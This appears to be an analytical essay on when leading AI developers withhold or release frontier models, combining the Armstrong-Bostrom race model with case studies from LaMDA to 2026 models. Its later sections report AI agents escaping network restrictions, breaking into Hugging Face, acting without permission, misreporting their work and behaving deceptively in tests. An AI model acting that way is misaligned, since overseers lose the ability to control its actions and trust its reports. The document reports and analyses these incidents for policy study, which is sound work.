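The best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), concerns safety precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability score drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the model subtracts its safety level from its capability score, and the team with the highest result wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

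A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Racing stops being worthwhile for it when

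s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1, without losing. With an enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of 0.25 cuts that to 50 per cent, and a lead of 0.5 or more lets the leader take every precaution. The more the teams hate each other, the larger the lead needed for the same level of safety, because rivals will take greater risks to win.

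Armstrong and colleagues also found that, in their model, danger rises when teams learn more about capabilities, including their own. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and μ set at 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if everyone knows everything. A general release moves the teams towards that last state, because competitors can test the released system. But a leader that discovers it is far ahead becomes safer, so the effect of a particular release depends on what it reveals.

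The teams in the model don't decide whether to release anything. There is one AI, one winner and no customers, so the teams can't learn from users. The model would come closer to describing release if safety were treated as time spent testing before launch. A large lead would then give a developer time for longer tests, but the developer might then sell the AI or keep it for itself. The model supports the view that a secure leader would be more careful, but it doesn't show that the leader would release step by step.

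### What imitators gain

Four years later, in 2017, one of the three, Nick Bostrom, argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if all developers had the same algorithms and code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would be close to the front. A leader in a tight race might be unable to pause. In his example, a team needs six more months to build and test controls after its AI is otherwise finished, and a less careful team overtakes it during that time. A leader might also be unable to use a safety method that made its AI run much more slowly.

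This suggests that helping imitators harms a developer by more than the 2 points in the table. A developer that shares its methods loses some sales, and may also lose the lead that lets it be careful. A secure leader would want to avoid losing its lead even if no imitator could catch up before its next model. The zero in the table holds for one round, but help given over several rounds could add up until the lead was no longer secure. A secure leader that counted this future loss would have another reason to hold.

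However, Bostrom's "openness" mainly means publishing code and scientific findings. A company can sell access to a model while keeping both secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and this helps imitators much less than full openness would.

He treats openness about capabilities separately. It could help society plan and help governments see when to step in, though he warns that in some models it might also intensify the race. He notes that these benefits don't require detailed technical information. A leader could therefore warn society by publishing test results and forecasts, or by giving private demonstrations, as OpenAI did with its voice-cloning tool.

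Bostrom argues that a project may lose little by being open early on, because the information would have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous. It could therefore start open and close later. But if it can close whenever it likes, its early openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the benefits of advanced AI. Releasing models doesn't credibly commit a developer to releasing later ones either. It might sell every model it builds for ten years because selling is the better choice each time, then keep the next one to itself.

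Bostrom was asking what would be good for the world and set aside the developer's own interests, though he mentions in passing that openness helps with recruitment and prestige. A leader with no competitor would still have those reasons to release, as well as the wish to impress investors.

### When the model can do research

The value of the freed computing depends on what the model can do, though the comparison so far has treated it as fixed. Chips serving customers can't run the model on the developer's own work at the same time. When models could do little research, that work was worth less than what customers paid. If a model can do a large part of the research on its successor, using the chips internally brings the next model sooner, and that model may speed up the one after it.

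Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's staff would need 12 months to build the next model unaided. If they use all the developer's chips to run the current model, they work twice as fast and finish in 6 months. If half the chips serve customers, they work only 1.5 times as fast and finish in 8 months. If the same is true of each model, a developer that keeps its models private will finish three in 18 months, while one that releases them will need 24. The gap grows faster if each model is also better at research than the last.

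In the table, this raises the value of freed computing. With close rivals, the developer holds its model back once that value passes 11, because 11 − 5 equals the 6 it would get by releasing. If its rivals also hold their models back, customers have no better model to switch to, and the value only has to pass 6. So several companies racing each other could all stop selling their best models, with competition driving them to use those models internally instead.

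If Altman and Pachocki are right about how soon AI will do a significant part of OpenAI's research, releasing models will be harder to justify commercially when that research is most productive.

The effect may be weaker than this. A developer that sells a model can still use it internally, and gives up only the chips that customers occupy. Sales also pay for more chips, so a company that stops selling may have less computing power a year later, unless investors cover the difference. Extra copies of a model may not help much if the research is waiting for a long training run or for a person to make a decision. Each of these would lower the value of freed computing, and in the table a secure leader releases if that value is below 2.

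Keeping a model inside the company can also cause harm that the table leaves out, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A model with hidden aims that worked on AI research could cause worse harm by passing those aims on to the models it helped to train. If the secure leader in the table expected internal use to harm it by more than 2, it would do better to release. But releasing would not remove that risk unless the company also restricted its own use of the model.

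Outsiders are less likely to notice such problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how companies may configure their internal systems differently from the ones they sell, give them privileged access and use them for high-stakes work. When a public product goes wrong, users complain and the company often improves it. Internal use draws no such complaints from the public, although it shapes the systems the public eventually gets. If a developer with no close rival withheld its models, the public would lose its chance to object.

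The law also gives developers a reason not to release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that developers have few duties to disclose what they build and use internally, and that most obligations begin when they release a system to outsiders. A company that keeps a model to itself can therefore avoid some of the paperwork, inspection and liability that would come with selling it. With no rival to take its customers, it would have less reason to accept those burdens.

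A developer could also release a smaller version of its best model that was cheaper to run and less dangerous. Suppose this version brought a secure leader 3 in new sales and 1 in learning, caused 1 in harm, and left half the chips free for internal work worth 2. The total would be 5, compared with 4 from holding and 2 from releasing the full model. With these numbers, a secure leader does best by selling the public modest improvements and keeping its strongest models for itself.

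## What did developers do with a lead before 2026?

A developer with a secure lead might do best by selling modest improvements and keeping its strongest models for itself, but developers have rarely been far enough ahead to try this. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score for each model. GPT-4 topped this index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it at the end of February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

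Companies held the lead for longer than these figures suggest, because a new model often replaced an older one from the same developer. By Epoch AI's release dates, OpenAI led from September 2024 until Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook it in late March 2025, and again from April to November 2025. Epoch also counts any gain as a change of leader, even if the gain is within the margin of error.

However, the index ranks only released models, so it can't show who is ahead inside the laboratories. A lead is secure when the developer expects to keep it, and the index doesn't measure expectations either. In hindsight, even GPT-4's lead wasn't secure, because Anthropic overtook it before OpenAI released anything that scored higher. OpenAI spent six months or more preparing GPT-4. At the pace since 2024, the top model would change three or four times in that period, so a developer that tested for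 as long would rarely still be ahead at the end.

### Google's LaMDA

Google is the best-known example of a leader that did not release its technology. It described a chatbot called Meena in a research paper in early 2020, then gave it more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2023, the technology was more powerful than anything else available at the time, though the reporters gave no measurements to support this. LaMDA's largest version had 137 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3, so any lead was in how well it held a conversation.

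Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed the company to let people use its chatbot. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, to add the chatbot to Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later to offer a public demonstration. The Meena team had also proposed a limited release like OpenAI's with GPT-2. Executives repeatedly turned them down. At its developer conference in May 2021, Google instead played two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. It named Assistant, Search and Workspace as products that might use such technology, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020* (2023). In August 2022 it began letting small groups of Americans try LaMDA on a few narrow tasks. The general public first got access in March 2023,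 through the chatbot Bard, 22 months after the conference.

Google cited safety as its reason for holding the chatbot back. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, told the *Journal* that leaders had rejected the early proposal because the chatbot did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. A spokesman later said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that is safe for daily use. Google had reason to be concerned, since Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, and tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist.

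Google was also protecting itself. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Gizmodo contrasted Google with start-ups that had little to lose. Current and former employees told the *Journal* that executives also worried about search advertising, which brought in most of the nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

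A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves less room for advertisements. If releasing one had cut Alphabet's revenue by 1 per cent, the company would have lost about $2.8 billion a year, far more than anyone then earned from chatbots. Google could have lost money by releasing a better product, whereas Arrow's monopolist gained something by using its invention.

The wait ended because of a competitor. Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and the day before a Microsoft event about adding OpenAI's technology to the search engine Bing. Google said there was so much excitement about the technology that it wanted to give Bard to testers even if it wasn't perfect. Ten weeks was probably too short to solve LaMDA's problems, so Google must have changed how it weighed them. It could fairly reply that its mistakes had become less damaging because ChatGPT had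 taught people to expect them from chatbots. Even so, an error in Bard's first advertisement helped to wipe about $100 billion off Alphabet's market value in a day.

Google also lost two researchers by holding back. De Freitas and Shazeer left in 2021 and founded Character, a start-up that released chatbots based on similar technology in 2022. Pichai had asked them to stay but had not promised a release.

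This case fits the prediction that a leader with a large existing business will hold back. It provides little evidence about the other reason for holding back, keeping computing power for internal use, because nothing in the *Journal*'s account suggests that Google needed LaMDA's chips for research. Google's fear of embarrassment seems to explain more, and a company without a famous brand would fear it less.

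### OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-3 gradually when it was ahead. The model had about ten times as many parameters as the largest comparable model before it. In June 2020 OpenAI gave a first group of users access through its API and put other applicants on a waiting list, which it kept until November 2021. It said it was starting small because it could not anticipate all the consequences of the technology, and it credited better safeguards when it dropped the list. By then the Israeli company AI21 Labs had been offering developers a model of similar size for three months. OpenAI may also have had too few chips to serve everyone, since GPT-3 was expensive to run.

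No rival sold a comparable model in June 2020, so competition cannot explain why OpenAI released GPT-3 at all, but commercial motives can. GPT-3 was the company's first commercial product and displaced no sales of an older one, so OpenAI had little to lose by launching it. The long waiting list is better evidence of caution than the launch, unless the shortage of chips caused it.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It said it had spent those seven months testing the model and making it safer. Midway through, it launched ChatGPT on the weaker GPT-3.5. For a few months, OpenAI did roughly what a secure leader should do according to the earlier arithmetic. It offered the public a modest improvement and kept the stronger model inside the company.

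OpenAI released GPT-4 without further delay, although its own forecasters had predicted that a longer delay would slow the race. Some members of the public had already used the model. On the day of the launch, Microsoft revealed that Bing's new chatbot, which it had opened to selected users in February, ran on an early version of GPT-4. Within days of getting access, users had reported disturbing conversations, and Microsoft limited the length of chats. So OpenAI's months of testing had not prevented these problems.

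OpenAI knew that others were close. In January 2023, Altman talked about what the whole industry would have in a few years. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-4, Anthropic released Claude and Google announced an API for its large model, PaLM. OpenAI's conduct is therefore evidence of how a leader behaves when it expects rivals to catch up.

In the year after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI mostly widened access and cut prices. Paying ChatGPT users got GPT-4 at once, paying API customers got it in July, and a cheaper version, GPT-4 Turbo, followed in November. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. This looks like a leader that feels no pressure to outdo its own product, as the replacement effect predicts. It could equally be the ordinary pace of development, since GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3.

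A later delay fits the commercial explanation better. OpenAI presented its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, while o1 led Epoch's index, and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. In February 2025 it built a version of o3 into Deep Research, and Altman said that OpenAI would not sell o3 as a separate model. He reversed this in April, citing difficulties in combining o3 with GPT-5. OpenAI released o3 about three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in the index. The timing may be a coincidence, because OpenAI had kept working on o3 since December.

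### Anthropic's first Claude

Anthropic gave up a chance to launch a chatbot before ChatGPT. The company wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before deploying it publicly. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *TIME*, dates the end of training to that summer and reports that the chatbot was far more powerful than anything Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had seen before. No outside measurement of its capabilities exists, because Epoch's index does not score models from before 2023.

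Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay had lasted roughly six months, although by Anthropic's own dates, about a year passed between training and release. He said the company had been unsure how safe the model was and had not wanted to start a race. NDTV reported that he said on a 2026 podcast that an arms race might not have left enough time to build such systems safely. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), and Perrigo thought it had probably cost billions of dollars.

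A sacrifice of that size is better evidence of a safety motive than anything in the record of GPT-3 or LaMDA. But Anthropic could not have known in 2022 how much it was giving up, because nobody expected a chatbot to attract a million users in five days. Waiting was also easier for a company with about 50 employees, little experience of selling products, and a $500 million investment from the cryptocurrency firm FTX. Waiting benefited Anthropic too, because many people concerned about AI safety took the decision as proof that the company put safety before money. All these accounts date from after ChatGPT's success, when the decision had become part of the company's reputation.

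The race began even though Anthropic had waited to release its chatbot. *The Atlantic* reported in 2023 that rumours of the chatbot had helped push OpenAI into launching ChatGPT. If so, Anthropic gave up the benefits of being first without preventing the launch it feared. Amodei told Perrigo he suspected waiting had been right, but that the choice was "not totally clear-cut".

Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between it and the public state of the art had narrowed. On that reasoning, Anthropic's lead had been a reason to withhold Claude, even though being first is usually a commercial advantage.

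Anthropic treated its next lead differently. In March 2024 it began selling Claude 3 Opus, by some measures the most capable model then available to the public. A race was already under way, so holding the model back could no longer prevent one from starting. Anthropic also needed far more money, since Amodei expected a frontier model in 2024 to cost about $1 billion to train. Perrigo reported that critics accused the company of adding to dangerous competitive pressure by building frontier models. The change is consistent with Amodei's explanation, but it is also what one would expect of a small laboratory that had become a large business.

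### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after he left. The company planned to work directly on superintelligence and sell nothing until it had built it. SSI has never shown that it is ahead of other developers, so its conduct isn't evidence of how a leader behaves. Its plan matters because it rejected iterative deployment in principle, and because Sutskever has since moved towards iterative deployment.

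In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Sutskever said that the straight path was still "maybe" the plan. He saw merit in it because SSI could avoid the difficult trade-offs of market competition until it was ready, and could put nearly all its effort into research. SSI had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, but Sutskever argued that they use much of their computing power to serve customers and devote much of their staff's time to products, so the gap in resources for research was smaller than it looked.

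He gave two reasons why the plan might change. The first, which he called pragmatic, was that SSI might have to do something else first if superintelligence took a long time to build. The second was that he thought it valuable for the most powerful AI to be out in the world, where people can see it.

His argument for showing people AI does not depend on rivals. He said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", because people find it very hard to imagine systems that don't yet exist, much as the young struggle to imagine being old and frail. He thought most AI researchers can't imagine what is coming either. Reading an essay about AI may be interesting, he argued, but watching an AI do something affects people far more. As AI became visibly more powerful, he expected governments and the public to demand action, fierce competitors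 to work together on safety, and companies to become much more "paranoid" about their own systems.

Patel also argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system had become safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. Sutskever replied that he would release even a superintelligence gradually, and that the only question was what a company should release first. He imagined something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns each job by doing it, so deployment would involve a period of trial and error.

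Releasing a finished superintelligence to more and more people or jobs would be a staged release, and the public would get no weaker system beforehand. Deploying AI incrementally and in advance would instead let people use weaker systems first, which is what OpenAI means by iterative deployment. Sutskever changed his mind about incremental deployment, but he said only that it might affect SSI's plans.

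He is an unusually useful witness because he had no product to defend and had built a company to escape market pressure. He still faced some of that pressure, though, since Meta had tried to buy SSI and then hired away one of its co-founders. A company that says it might sell something also appeals more to investors than one that promises not to. And a company can show AI to the public without selling it.

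Patel suggested that the first company to find the right approach would reveal it to others by releasing a product. Sutskever answered that it would not be clear how to replicate it, but that rivals would learn that something different was possible. A secure leader that followed his advice would give up some of its lead for public understanding.

### Ahead of the public, but not of each other

| Model or company | Evidence of a lead | Period without general release | Stated reason | What ended the wait | Other explanations |
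|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | About ten times larger than earlier comparable models | 17 months | Unforeseeable uses | Better safeguards, according to OpenAI | Too few chips; a rival already on sale |
| LaMDA | *Journal* report, without measurements | 22 months from the 2021 demonstration | Safety and fairness | ChatGPT | Reputation; search advertising |
| First Claude | Anthropic's account | Six months to a year | Safety research; fear of a race | A narrower gap after ChatGPT | Small staff; ample funding |
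| GPT-4 | 352 days at the top of Epoch's index after release | 7 months | Testing and safety work | OpenAI's own schedule | Preparation of products |
| SSI | None | Everything since 2024 | Freedom from market pressure | Still "maybe" waiting in November 2025 | Nothing ready to sell |

By late August 2022, Google had LaMDA, Anthropic had Claude and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, but the general public couldn't use any of them. Each company was well ahead of the products people could buy, but probably not far ahead of the other two. A developer that compared itself only with released products could have mistaken its position for a secure lead.

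Several companies had unreleased chatbots at the same time, and when one of them finally launched a product, schools and regulators were unprepared. This gives some support to Altman's warning about capability overhang, at least for companies with rivals.

The cases give some support to the idea that rivals bring releases forward, most clearly at Google. They also suggest that companies wait longer when they have an existing business to protect. Google had the most to lose from a new kind of product and waited longest, while OpenAI had almost no existing sales to protect and released GPT-3 when no rival was close behind. Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern, because it had no sales to protect and still held Claude back.

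These cases can't reliably show how often leading developers withhold models. If LaMDA and Claude count as withheld and GPT-3 and GPT-4 as released, the split is two to two. Even if the four decisions were independent, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of leaders that withhold would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. They were not independent, because Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI and took part in the decision to release it before they decided to withhold Claude. The sample also leaves out any developer that kept a strong model private and never told anyone.

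A few cases can still disprove sweeping claims. OpenAI released GPT-3 gradually even though no comparable competitor was on the market, and Anthropic at first declined to sell Claude even though it was a promising product. Neither company could count on keeping its lead, so neither faced the choice that a secure leader would face year after year. Developers also had less to fear from their models then than they do now. Google worried about offensive or false answers, Anthropic worried mainly about a race, and neither had a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own.

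## What do the models held back in 2026 show?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had models that could find and exploit software flaws with little human help, and each held some of them back while the other was close behind. This makes 2026 a better test of how rivals affect a developer's choices than the years of LaMDA and GPT-3. Both companies waited, so competition does not always force a release. If a lead allows a developer to wait, one with a secure lead would probably hold back more than either company did.

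### The four-month wait for Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026. It announced Mythos in April, calling it too dangerous for the public, and offered it only to a limited set of partners working on cyberdefence. An unauthorised group got access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay by a software developer. Anthropic made Mythos-class models generally available in June. Amodei says the company had stronger safeguards against hackers by then.

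Amodei gave this account on 21 October, in a reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned Anthropic's commitment to safety. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei listed nine decisions, including the Mythos delay, that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. In the reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational" and that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

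The dates make this plausible. If Anthropic's lead was five or six months, a four-month wait used up most of the time in which it could have sold a model that no competitor could match. A competitor did catch up at about that speed. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that US officials had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had capabilities similar to those that led them to restrict Anthropic's models.

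The wait may also have given defenders time to prepare. Amodei says that many companies secured their systems before models with similar hacking skills became widely available. Constantin reports that in October Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If the partners started work when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, they had about two months before its general release and about six before Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3. This is the kind of adaptation buffer Toner describes. But Amodei did not say how many flaws the partners fixed, and Anthropic is the only source for both his claim and the GLM-5.3 comparison.

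Safety may not fully explain the delay. A model as capable as Mythos was probably expensive to run, and Anthropic may not have had enough chips to offer it to everyone. Calvin's list of complaints includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing, which suggests that the company needed far more than it had. A price high enough to cover the running costs might also have put off most customers. Amodei mentions neither chips nor price in his account of the delay. But a shortage wouldn't explain why Anthropic chose partners in cyberdefence, since a company trying only to earn the most from scarce chips would have served whoever paid most.

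Anthropic could also use the model internally. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February and 26 per cent by August. METR, an evaluation group, spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though the multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR thought about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Tech Trenches, which reports these figures, adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If Mythos was helping with this research from February, Anthropic gave up sales while it held the model back but may have kept much of its technical lead.

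From what is public, government pressure explains less of the delay. In early June, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary review of the strongest models. Developers could give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group. Anthropic had already had Mythos for about four months when the order was issued. Officials also made Anthropic suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls, but this happened after the general release. Private contacts with officials could have mattered earlier. In February, Anthropic was in an open dispute with the US Department of War, and Amodei says the dispute could have seriously damaged the company's future.

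Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, and does not think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. He does not say whether the Mythos decision was one of those.

The estimates of Anthropic's lead and of what it lost by waiting come from Anthropic, and Amodei published them while defending the company's reputation. A company driven by revenue would also have waited if it were short of chips or had a valuable internal use for the model, so the delay is weaker evidence of a safety motive than he suggests. It is still some evidence, because a company that cared only about revenue would be unlikely to have spent four months on safeguards if it had the chips to sell the model and its lead was running out.

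Anthropic says that it released the models when its safeguards were ready, but its closest rival was also about to catch up, so either could explain the timing. Anthropic also began to deploy the first Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed. Outsiders cannot tell from either case what Anthropic would have done if the gap had not narrowed.

### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted abilities

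OpenAI instead released its strongest hacking model, GPT-6 Astra, to the public but kept the model's full hacking ability for a small group of testers. Within four weeks it had also paused some of its training and shelved Astra's successor.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and slowed its work on the model |
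| 1 September | OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level |
| 3 September | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | During a training run, an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot |
| 25 September | OpenAI reported the incident and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| 28 September | *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October |

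Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold* explains that Critical, the top level in OpenAI's safety framework, applies to models that could create entirely new ways of causing serious harm. The level below, High, covers models that make existing threats worse. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and write programs to exploit them without human guidance at each stage. OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, so the rating did not prevent a release.

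The release also came quickly. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still unsure on 7 August how dangerous Astra was. It was selling the model 27 days later. It had spent about seven months on GPT-4, though the comparison is rough because OpenAI may have started testing Astra long before August and had learned a lot about testing since 2023. Even so, a developer with no close rival would have had little reason to hurry with the first model it had ever rated Critical.

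Anthropic had limited who could use Mythos. OpenAI instead offered Astra widely but made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. This is closer to iterative deployment, because OpenAI can learn from how ordinary users use the new model, including how they try to get around the refusals. It is also riskier, since anyone who gets past the refusals has a model with Critical abilities.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to release a model with such abilities, since holding back one it thought so highly of would have been expensive. It advertised a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, though most buyers could not use the model for advanced hacking. In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, calls the model a "generational leap" and says that people might eventually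 see it as the arrival of AGI.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

The agent that escaped on 20 September got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used a public chatbot, but it did little harm. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the company's monitoring flagged the behaviour after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That is a long delay for a system that can act on its own, particularly since other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

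In the pause that followed, OpenAI went beyond holding back a product and stopped its own staff from running its most capable models with tools. It gave up some of the internal use that can make withholding a model worthwhile. OpenAI's training was still on hold when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic had done something similar over the summer. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, it paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. So both companies stopped work despite a close race, but only after something had gone wrong.

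The agent in the September incident was not running on GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI gave other reasons for shelving that model. In internal tests, the model continued tasks without asking for permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

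OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less prone to what it calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished, which is an improvement customers want. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. If the same training makes a model both more persistent and less obedient, safety conflicts with sales, and OpenAI gave up some sales by holding the model back.

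The decision also showed the value of comparing a model with the previous one, since OpenAI could see that this one behaved worse. OpenAI's standard is still hard to judge from outside because the company has not published a figure for how much unauthorised behaviour is too much. The UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

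OpenAI also had commercial, legal and political reasons to hold the model back. A model that misreports its work is a worse product as well as a less safe one, and GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so many buyers of the new version would have switched from it. Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and was asking a court to stop it deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee planned a hearing on rogue AI agents for the same week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

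But holding the model back gave rivals an immediate opening. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 the day the news came out, one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI has lost time and sales, but it can still use the work because it plans to train the underlying model further for later versions of GPT-6.

### Anthropic's delays in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. The company had listed on Nasdaq eleven days earlier. His essay described delays at several stages of a model's life.

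| Stage | What Anthropic did | When the delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Moved the start of its next model's training from November to January | In January, or later if Amodei is not satisfied with progress on safety and security |
| Use in research | Adopted a 14-day wait before any new model that advances the frontier can help to improve later models | After 14 days for each model, though Anthropic may lengthen the wait |
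| Internal deployment | Delayed full use of one frontier model by its staff | After more testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
| General release | Paused the release of new frontier models | When its misuse classifiers are good enough |

Some reports treated the pauses in pretraining and release as one. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text and other data. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's release. But in the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes from Amodei's essay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, the six weeks apply only to pretraining. Amodei gave no date for the end of the release pause.

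Tech Trenches argues that outsiders cannot confirm the pretraining delay, because they never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts, and because Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The essay also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. On this view, the delay did not hold back anything Anthropic could have sold that quarter.

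A commenter under StanislavKrym's post had a similar doubt, suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that racing ahead under cover of such a public statement would be such a serious deception that someone inside the company would probably expose it.

The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, filed on 26 October, is better evidence for the delay than the essay. Anthropic had already stated there that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. The company has also given staff from METR and other outside organisations "employee-like access", so they might be able to check the dates. The essay does not say that anyone checks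 the 14-day wait.

Anthropic used the time to move technical staff from building models to work on alignment, security and monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens had moved and that the company was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. These figures also come from the company. But moving that many people is harder to fake than a start date that no outsider has seen, because the staff know whether they moved.

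Estimates of how much Anthropic gave up differ. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a much lower estimate. A model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Because Anthropic did not stop its other research, more than nine-tenths of the six weeks would have no effect. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

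The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. Lifland's group estimates that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait also affects a developer's use of its newest model to build the next one, which is the advantage that makes withholding attractive.

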